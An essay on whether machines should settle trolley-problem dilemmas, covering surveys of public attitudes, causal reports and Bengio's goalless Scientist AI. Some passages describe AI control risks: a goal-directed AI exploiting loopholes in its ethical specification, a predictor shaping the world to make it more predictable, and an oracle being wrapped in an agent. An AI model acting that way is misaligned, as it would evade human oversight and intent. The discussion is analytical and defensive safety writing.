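Eggert adds that morality involves more than deciding what to do, because people may also owe something to those whose rights they have infringed. A machine cannot take on that obligation, but the company that runs it can, provided the company does not treat the machine's decision as final.

### One verdict for everyone

Even a machine that reasoned well might lack the standing to impose its answer. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) asks who has the right to choose an AI's principles and whether these should come from one person, one society or the whole world. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises an article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov about three ways of choosing them. Developers can collect the public's judgements, train a model on people's ratings of its answers, or train it to follow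 a written list of principles. Schuster and Kilov argue that none of these gives enough reason to think a controversial verdict correct, or enough political legitimacy to impose it on people who disagree. The argument against letting a machine decide is then:

1. Reasonable people disagree about some sacrifices of one person for five.
2. Nobody may impose a disputed verdict on others without either good evidence that it is correct or a fair procedure that authorises it.
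3. The verdict of a company's AI has neither.
4. The AI therefore lacks the authority to decide such cases for everyone.

One reply is that the bystander has no authority either, since nobody chose him to decide. But he decides only once, and the next bystander may decide differently. A single system installed in millions of machines would turn one side of a reasonable disagreement into a standing policy, so it needs more authority than he does.

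The third premise is the weakest because it could stop being true. A parliament can authorise a rule for machines as it authorises a speed limit, and people who voted against the limit still have reason to obey it. Germany has done this for part of the problem by forbidding vehicles to weight lives by personal characteristics. The authority then comes from the law, which the machine only applies, so this reply does not help a company that wants its AI to work out the answer itself.

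Bentham's Bulldog would dispute premise 2. On some plausible views, the quality of a decision matters, not who makes it. Patients do not expect researchers to hold a vote among people who know nothing about cancer before developing a treatment, and few people object to keeping children from voting. But doctors can show that a treatment works, whereas nobody has shown that pushing the man is right. The essay also proposes that if there are no moral facts, an AI should act as a parliament of moral theories would, with seats in proportion to the views people would hold after reflection. Such a parliament can divide money or land among its parties, but it must either turn the trolley or not, so the people on the losing side will want a reason to accept the procedure.

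### What people say they want

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared judgements about humans and robots in two online experiments with 316 people altogether. A train with four miners aboard has lost its brakes and will hit a wall unless a repairman or a repair robot diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. People expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the repairman. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle and Scheutz, found in three further studies that people blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, while the reverse was true for a human.

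Later work supports the difference in blame better than the difference in expectations. Chen and Xie report in *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026) that Malle's group found, across thirteen studies, that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas but blame humans less for failing to act. They attribute the lower blame to empathy with the human. However, Chu and Liu (2023) found that more people wanted a robot than a human to make the sacrifice when saving the others required using the victim as a means. This resembles Yudkowsky's view that the ban applies more strictly to people than to machines.

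Chen and Xie report that Kneer and Viehoff (2025) asked about dividing scarce resources and found that people more often wanted an AI than a human to choose fairness over the greatest total benefit. We therefore can't conclude that people simply want machines to save as many lives as possible. Kneer and Viehoff expect no such difference between AI and human deciders in ordinary trolley cases, where most people already favour saving the larger number.

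How people perceive the machine's mind may also matter. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments from which the researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. When people think a machine is more able to plan and act, they judge it more as they would a human.

Chen and Xie ran their own experiment in August 2025 with 1,002 American adults, recruited to resemble the population in sex, age and ethnicity. Each person read one of four versions of the mine train story and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether the agent should do it. In the fourth version, the question was about programming the robot to divert it.

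| Whose conduct people judged | Permissible | Should |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot by about 10 percentage points, even though every robot has a programmer. Chen and Xie suggest that people may accept a sacrifice in one tragic case but object to making it a standing policy, or that they may object to giving a machine such a task at all. The evidence for the effect is only moderate. The difference between the two descriptions of the robot is statistically significant, but neither version with engineers differs significantly from the repairman version on what the agent should do.

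Eighty-nine survey respondents said that diverting the train was impermissible but that the agent should do it anyway. Chen and Xie suggest that a duty to save lives may override the ban on killing without cancelling it. Some of these people may instead have used "should" to mean what they hoped would happen.

None of these studies examined whether a machine should make the decision at all. Bigman and Gray (2018) addressed this kind of question in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, which reports nine studies of people in the United States and Canada. In most of them, each person read about either a human or a computer that would make a decision, and rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for that human or computer to make it.

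| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole for prisoners | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

People preferred the human even when the human and the machine had made the same decision with the same good result, so fear that the machine would choose badly does not fully explain the preference. They also rated machines as somewhat less able to think and far less able to feel, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the preference. Yet giving the computer an expressive voice and having it claim to feel emotions did not make its decisions significantly more acceptable, perhaps because people found it eerie.

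People were more willing to choose a computer when they could see that it outperformed a doctor. When both succeeded 75 per cent of the time, 7 per cent of people chose the computer. When the computer succeeded 95 per cent of the time, 72 per cent chose it. But when each person read about only one of them, people rated the computer with the 95 per cent record slightly below the doctor with 75 per cent (2.63 against 2.94), although this difference could be due to chance. In another study, 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery. Four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 64 chose a doctor who would hear the computer's recommendation first.

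These results are compatible with Malle's. A person can think that no robot should control the switch, but that a robot that does control it should save the four. Surveys that include only the question of what the robot should do will make the public look more comfortable with such machines than it is.

### What attitudes can justify

Scheutz and Malle propose using findings about people's expectations to inform the functional, moral and legal requirements for robots that may take or save lives, to make the robots' actions as acceptable to people as possible. This is sensible as a way to gain acceptance. A hospital that ignored Bigman and Gray's results might buy a computer that patients refuse to use, and legislators have reason to know what voters will tolerate.

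What people find acceptable may differ, however, from what is morally permissible. If people blame robots for doing nothing, a manufacturer could build robots that always act, out of concern for its own reputation rather than for the people on the tracks. A survey can show that people perceive machines as lacking minds, but it cannot show that machines lack moral standing, because people may be wrong about which things have minds.

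Surveys can also show when an attitude depends on a factual belief. The jump from 7 to 72 per cent suggests that many people drop their objection to the computer when given evidence that it saves more patients. Those who still chose the doctor may have doubted the figures, or they may agree with Eggert that some decisions belong to people. Better data could remove only the doubt about the figures.

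Chen and Xie point out that engineers could build a machine to do what people think a human should do, what people think a machine should do, or what people think engineers should program it to do. The answers to these three questions may differ, and a survey cannot show which question engineers should ask. Bigman and Gray also leave open whether their participants, who were judging strangers' cases, would answer the same way if the patient were their own child.

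## Machines that report causal facts and leave the decision to people

People can consult a machine in a trolley case without asking it the moral question. A signaller may know exactly what she thinks about sacrificing one person for five and still not know whether the trolley can stop in time, or whether the man on the spur can jump clear. A causal report would give her those facts and no verdict. For each option, it would cover:

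1. what would happen to each person
2. how probable that is
3. who would bear the harm
4. whether the rescue of the others depends on that harm

With invented probabilities, a report on the Switch Case might read:

> If you leave the lever alone, the trolley will probably reach the five people on the main track (0.95) and kill them all. The man on the spur is in no danger. If you throw the lever, the trolley will leave the main track and the five will be safe, whatever happens to the man on the spur. He will probably die (0.8), unless he gets clear in time.

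A report on the Footbridge Case might read:

> If you do nothing, the trolley will probably reach the five people on the track (0.95), and all five will then die. The man beside you is in no danger. If you push him off the bridge, the trolley will hit him and he will almost certainly die (0.99). The collision may stop the trolley (0.6). If it does not, the five will be in the same danger as before. Pushing him will help them only if the trolley hits him.

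A defender of double effect would look first at the last sentence of each report, which a consequentialist could skip, but the probabilities matter to both. Doing nothing leads to 4.75 expected deaths in either case. Throwing the lever leads to 0.8, and pushing the man leads to 2.89 (0.99 for him and 0.4 × 4.75 for the five), so the case for pushing is much weaker. Some of Greene and colleagues' participants had similar doubts about such plans, although the stories stipulated that the plans would work. In a report, the doubt would appear as a number that people could check.

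Besides these four items, Kamm would need to know how the one person dies, because the rescue does not depend on that death in either the Gas Case or the Switch Case. A report could state, for instance, that making the gas releases the fumes, and let the reader work out whether the death results from the rescue.

### A machine that predicts but has no goals

Scientist AI is the closest thing to a real plan for such a machine. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act by themselves. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI. He and his colleagues want it to help scientists and check what other AIs do, but its answers would also be close to what a causal report needs.

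The system's world model would generate theories about what causes what and weight each one by how simple it is and how well it fits the data. Its inference machine would take a question and a possible answer, and use all the weighted theories to estimate the probability that the answer is true. Suppose two theories are equally simple and fit the data equally well, but one gives the man on the footbridge a 0.9 chance of stopping the trolley if pushed, and the other gives him a 0.3 chance. The system would give each theory a weight of 0.5 and answer 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. A system that used only the first theory would answer 0.9, which might lead someone to push the man.

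Bengio and colleagues think that an AI needs intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world to escape human control. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and could affect the world only through its answers. They also argue that people want an AI that makes life-and-death decisions to make them ethically, but that it seems impossible to define right and wrong formally without listing every case. An AI that pursues a goal can then exploit whatever the definition leaves out, much as people look for loopholes in a law. This problem applies directly to trolley cases, where Kamm's repeated repairs to her principle suggest that Bengio and colleagues are right about how hard it is to write such a definition.

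A system that learns from human writing will come across many moral opinions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that it store most text as a record of who said what. Whether someone said that torture is wrong is a factual question, whatever one thinks about torture. The system would then treat the claim as one possible explanation of why the person made it, and estimate how likely the claim is to be true. For moral claims, the paper does not guarantee that these estimates will approach the truth. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build this system, called Scientist AI. The design fits LawZero's principle, adopted from science, of describing what is and not prescribing what ought to be. Scientist AI could report that most philosophers in a survey would throw the switch, but that would not be a finding that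 they are right.

### Objections to Scientist AI, and its progress

A machine's answers can change the world even if the machine has no goals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) classifies a question-answering system as an agent whose actions consist of text. The 2025 proposal includes a similar caveat and describes how this could go wrong. If developers rewarded the system for long-run accuracy, it might learn to give answers that made the world easier to predict. The proposed remedy is to train the system on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after someone reads an answer.

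This does not solve the problem of self-fulfilling predictions. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed. If the system answers 0.1, investors stay away and 0.1 becomes correct, but if it answers 0.9, they invest and 0.9 becomes correct. Her question gives the system no reason to choose one number over the other, yet the choice influences her future. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the answer had no effect on anyone. Heitzig objects that the founder will read the answer, so it would not describe her actual situation.

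Heitzig proposes that the system report a range of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion. Suppose a transplant team succeeds half the time if it hears no forecast, while a forecast of *p* changes its success rate to 0.4 + 0.4*p*, because confident teams work better. A forecast of 0.5 would make the rate 0.6, and a forecast of 0.6 would make it 0.64. Repeating this step leads to about 0.67, the only forecast that matches the success rate it produces. His rule would have the system report the range from 0.5 to 0.67. Most trolley reports would not need this, since a trolley's path doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it.

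Users can also supply the goals that the designers left out. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to achieve some aim, and have another program carry out the answers. With causal reports, a few lines of code could read the report on each option, add up the expected deaths and move the lever, so the combined system would make the decision. Companies may have reasons to build such a system. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that economic pressure will reduce human oversight and favour fully autonomous systems. Bengio acknowledges, in the interview summarised in Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), that most leading laboratories still prefer agents.

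*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) asks who would have access to such a system, since accurate answers are a source of power. It also cites a 2012 argument that isolating an AI offers little protection if its aims conflict with those of its users. The 2026 safety paper replies to such worries that developers would train Scientist AI in a way that makes it unlikely to form preferences at all, rather than try to confine a finished superintelligence.

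The paper supports this with a theorem that limits the chance of training producing a dangerous system to the product of two numbers. The theorem groups all the systems that training could start from by how well they fit the data. The first number is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group, and the second is the factor by which training could raise that share by accident. If at most one system in a million were dangerous in any group and training raised this at most a hundredfold, the chance would be at most one in ten thousand. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, and training would never reward the system for producing them.

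But the paper's theorem explicitly excludes harm from deliberate misuse and from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, which are the errors that matter most at a railway switch. One honest mistake, such as reporting 0.6 when the true figure is 0.1, could lead someone to push a man to his death without saving anyone. The paper also sets requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but doesn't provide a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

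The first use will be as a guardrail, which estimates the probability that another AI's action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. A guardrail does more than report, because somebody has to choose which harm it checks for. If a railway used one in the Switch Case, whoever defined the harm would settle whether the switch could be thrown. If the harm were "someone dies", throwing the switch would lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.8, and the guardrail would allow it. If the harm were "someone dies who was in no danger", throwing the switch would raise the probability from 0 to 0.8, and the guardrail would block it.

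### Whether a causal report is morally neutral

A causal report is appealing because people who disagree about morality could all accept it. That agreement would be impossible if causal claims already contained moral ones, and there are several reasons to think many do.

The first concerns causation by omission, or causing something by failing to act. In an example the philosopher Sarah McGrath discussed in 2005, a man promises to water his neighbour's plant but forgets, and the plant dies. People naturally say that his failure killed it. Nobody says that the whole street killed it, although the plant would also have lived if anyone else there had watered it. McGrath concluded that an omission counts as a cause only if the missing act would have been normal, in a sense that includes what someone ought to have done. If she is right, a machine's report that lists the bystander's inaction as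 a cause of five deaths favours Frowe's view that he must throw the switch over Thomson's later view that he must not.

Norms also affect which of several acts people call the cause. In one story that Nie and colleagues gave people, an office computer usually crashes if two employees log on together. Company policy reserves it for Lauren in the mornings, but one morning both she and Jane log on, and it crashes. The crash needed both of them, but 92 per cent of respondents agreed that Jane had caused it. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe suggested in 2009 that people pick out the abnormal factor because it is usually the one worth changing. In 2015 Halpern and Hitchcock built this idea into causal models by ranking possible situations according to how normal they are.

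A trolley accident can depend both on a mechanic having skipped the brake inspection and on workmen being on the track. A machine's report that called the mechanic "the cause" would rely on a rule about inspections as well as on physics. The rule may be good, but readers would be wrong to think the machine's measurements had established his guilt.

The word "harm" raises a related difficulty. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define it, roughly, as an event causing a person to end up below his default, the level of well-being he could expect. In their example, a self-driving car comes upon a stationary car, has no time to hand control to its driver, Bob, and steers into the safety fence, injuring him. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely. If Bob's default is arriving unhurt, the car harmed him, but if his default is the best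 result the car could have achieved, it may not have.

Beckers and colleagues see this dependence on a default as an advantage, because it shows what people are disagreeing about. They describe a patient who dies after a hospital's software misses a tumour that surgeons could have removed. The family compares his death with what would probably have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital replies that the software is more accurate than doctors overall, and that it is fairer to compare his death with other results of using the software. Both sides could accept the same account of what happened and still disagree about whether he was harmed.

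*Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm relative to a default action instead of a default level of well-being, arguing that the latter can classify an act as harmful when people would not. The choice of definition could change a report on the Switch Case. A bystander who leaves the lever alone harms nobody if that is the default action, but he harms five people if everyone's default is staying alive and omissions can be causes.

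Adding up the harms is a further choice. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows that simply summing everyone's expected harm can lead to inappropriate answers. The sample reports therefore give no totals and leave readers to decide whether to add up the figures, as Parfit would, or refuse to, as Taurek would.

### What a machine can state without taking sides

Most of these moral judgements enter a report through particular words, which it can leave out. People who disagree about whether the forgetful neighbour killed the plant can agree that it would have lived if he had watered it. Similarly, Frowe and Thomson can both accept that the five will die if the bystander leaves the lever alone. People often need a view about who should have acted differently to say who caused an outcome, but they can predict what would happen after each choice without one. The sample reports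 list who would live and who would die, without using the words "cause" or "harm".

Some claims about causes don't depend on norms. Sarmiento and colleagues describe their definition of causation as factual and independent of policy choices. In their river example, the program identifies both factories as causes, whether or not either had permission to discharge its waste. But people who ask who caused something usually want to know who is to blame, which the program doesn't determine. A report could use such a definition to list contributing causes, provided it didn't present one of them as *the* cause.

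However carefully a report is worded, somebody has to decide which options to include, how far ahead to look and which facts about people to mention. Sarmiento and colleagues give the example of a compulsory vaccine to which part of the population is allergic. The ethical question changes radically if most of the allergic people belong to one ethnic group, so a report that left this out would hide a possible injustice. In a trolley case, however, mentioning the ethnicity of the man on the spur would invite prejudice. The designer couldn't decide when to include ethnicity just by following a rule to stick to the facts.

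The choice of which facts to include in a causal report therefore can't be neutral, even if the report states them neutrally. The report still has a considerable advantage over a verdict, because a reader can ask for a missing fact without first settling a moral dispute. A hospital could publish a list of what every report must contain and let its committee ask the machine further questions. The committee would still rely on variables that somebody chose, but it could find out what they were and ask for others.

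### Whether people would really be deciding

The sample report on the Switch Case is about 80 words long and takes most people around 20 seconds to read, which is too long in most trolley cases. Bob's car would hit the stationary car in eight seconds, but its procedure for handing over control allows him ten. Reports are better suited to slower decisions, such as planning the evacuation of a flooded valley or choosing a machine's rule in advance.

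Even with plenty of time, a person may approve whatever the machine presents. Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's output automation bias. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reported evidence of something similar in trolley cases. They found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about sacrificing one person to save five. They also showed 767 Americans a version of the Switch or Footbridge Case with a statement from ChatGPT for or against the sacrifice. People's judgements tended to follow the statement, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Most said they would have given the same answer without it, so they seem to have underestimated its influence.

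In a later experiment, the same researchers found that people followed advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a human. The researchers suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, asking a machine to explain its verdict would not be enough to make people think for themselves.

Myers and Everett found in 2025 that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, and trusted both less when the advice was utilitarian. Even people who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with the AI more often in future than with a human. These results are compatible with Krügel's. Someone can distrust advisers in general and still be swayed by a particular piece of advice, especially if she has no firm view of her own, so distrust is not a reliable protection.

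All these studies tested advice about what to do. A causal report gives no such advice, so it cannot sway people as directly. It could still influence them through emphasis, for instance by describing the five people in detail and the one in a single word. People may also assume that a machine recommends the option it lists first. Hospitals could test for this by giving committees the same report with the options in a different order. They could also plant an obvious error in some practice reports and count how many committees notice. If the order changes the decision, or committees miss the errors, they are not deciding independently.

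### Facts from a machine, morals from a person

One reason for dividing the work in this way comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In 2021 he argued that people may rely on experts for theoretical advice, such as which of two loans is cheaper, but should take moral advice only from someone with moral authority. Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, an essay by the ethicist Nikolaj Møller, sets out the rest of his argument:

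1. Moral authority requires wisdom, compassion and trustworthiness.
2. People recognise these qualities through facial expressions, body language and tone of voice.
3. A machine has none of these, so nobody can recognise it as a moral authority.
4. People should therefore not follow its moral advice.

A causal report is theoretical advice by Sparrow's standard, so his argument gives no reason to avoid such reports. His argument does count against letting a machine recommend diverting the trolley.

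Møller answers the second premise with the case of a paralysed veteran who speaks through a robotic voice. His words alone can show that he is wise and compassionate. Møller also imagines Henry, a shy Christian with excellent judgement about Christian morality, whom hardly anybody regards as an authority. People who know how good his judgement is still have reason to follow his advice. Møller concludes that what matters is whether the adviser judges better than the person asking, and that people can look for relevant experience and freedom from bias as credentials.

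Møller's examples are convincing against Sparrow, but the first credential, moral experience, is hard to apply to the footbridge. Møller thinks people gain this experience partly by observing the consequences of their actions. Someone deciding whether to step in when a colleague is harassed can learn this way, because she may later see whether it helped. In the Footbridge Case everyone already knows the consequences, so a machine that had seen a thousand such deaths would have no better claim to know whether saving five people justifies the push.

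The essay also describes an imaginary future in which the law requires everyone to follow a moral adviser worn on the wrist. Racism and corruption decline, but people no longer deliberate about what to do. Even without such a law, people could stop deliberating if they automatically agreed with a machine. This is a reason to care about how a machine presents its answers as well as whether they are correct.

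### Between a report and a verdict

Some people will want more help than a list of facts. Designers can offer it without having the machine decide, in several ways.

| Design | What the person on the footbridge might read |
|---|---|
| Verdict conditional on a principle | Double effect forbids the push. A rule of minimising expected deaths requires it. |
| Questions for reflection | Would you give the same answer if a trapdoor dropped him and nobody touched him? |
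| Reasons on both sides | Pushing him gives five people a chance to live. It also uses his body to stop the trolley. |
| Refusal | This system does not advise on whether to kill one person to save others. |

Conditional verdicts are the easiest to build, since programs such as HERA already check an act against whichever principle the user selects. They also keep it clear that the user chose the principle. But she might keep trying principles until one allowed what she already wanted to do. Showing her the results for several principles together would make this harder to hide.

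However, a user who selects a moral principle may still leave part of the decision to the programmer. One principle in Sarmiento and colleagues' survey judges each act by its single worst consequence. If the causal model lists "five people die" as one consequence, leaving the lever alone has the worst result, so the principle forbids it. If the model lists five separate deaths, none is worse than the workman's, and the principle gives no reason to turn the trolley. Taurek and Parfit disagreed over this same question, and the programmer has settled it before the user selects anything. A language model may also fail to apply the principle at all, as Engel and colleagues found when they tested GPT-4.

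Questions leave more of the reasoning to the person. The question in the table could help her find out whether she objects to pushing the man or to using him. But questions can also influence people, because their order can affect the answers, as in the experiments that Wiegmann and Waldmann discuss. A machine that chose its questions freely could steer someone without recommending anything. Asking everyone the same questions would limit this, as would varying their order and checking whether the answers change.

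Giving reasons on both sides suits an undecided person with time to think, and it is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI already ask of their models on contested topics. But it is hard to decide what belongs on each side. A reader will probably notice if the reasons for pushing fill a page and those against it fill a line, but she is less likely to notice if the machine has left out the best argument on one side. She may then take its summary for the whole debate. Krügel's later experiment also gives some grounds to doubt that reasons will make people deliberate, although it tested advice that took one side.

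A chatbot that refuses to answer protects people from a bad verdict but may also deprive them of useful information. It can decline to recommend the push and still explain that pushing would have only a 0.6 chance of stopping the trolley, which might dissuade someone. There may also be good reason to withhold facts, such as when a user seems to be planning a murder. Scientist AI's guardrail would work this way, replacing a risky prediction with no prediction. A machine that is already controlling a vehicle, however, cannot refuse to decide.

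A hospital could combine several of these designs. The committee would read the causal report first, and each member would write down a provisional decision and a reason for it. The machine would then show what different principles imply and display its questions. Members could still change their minds, but the hospital would have a record of what they thought when they had seen only the facts. If most of them switched to whichever decision matched the principle that appeared first, that would be good evidence that the machine was influencing their decisions as well as informing them.
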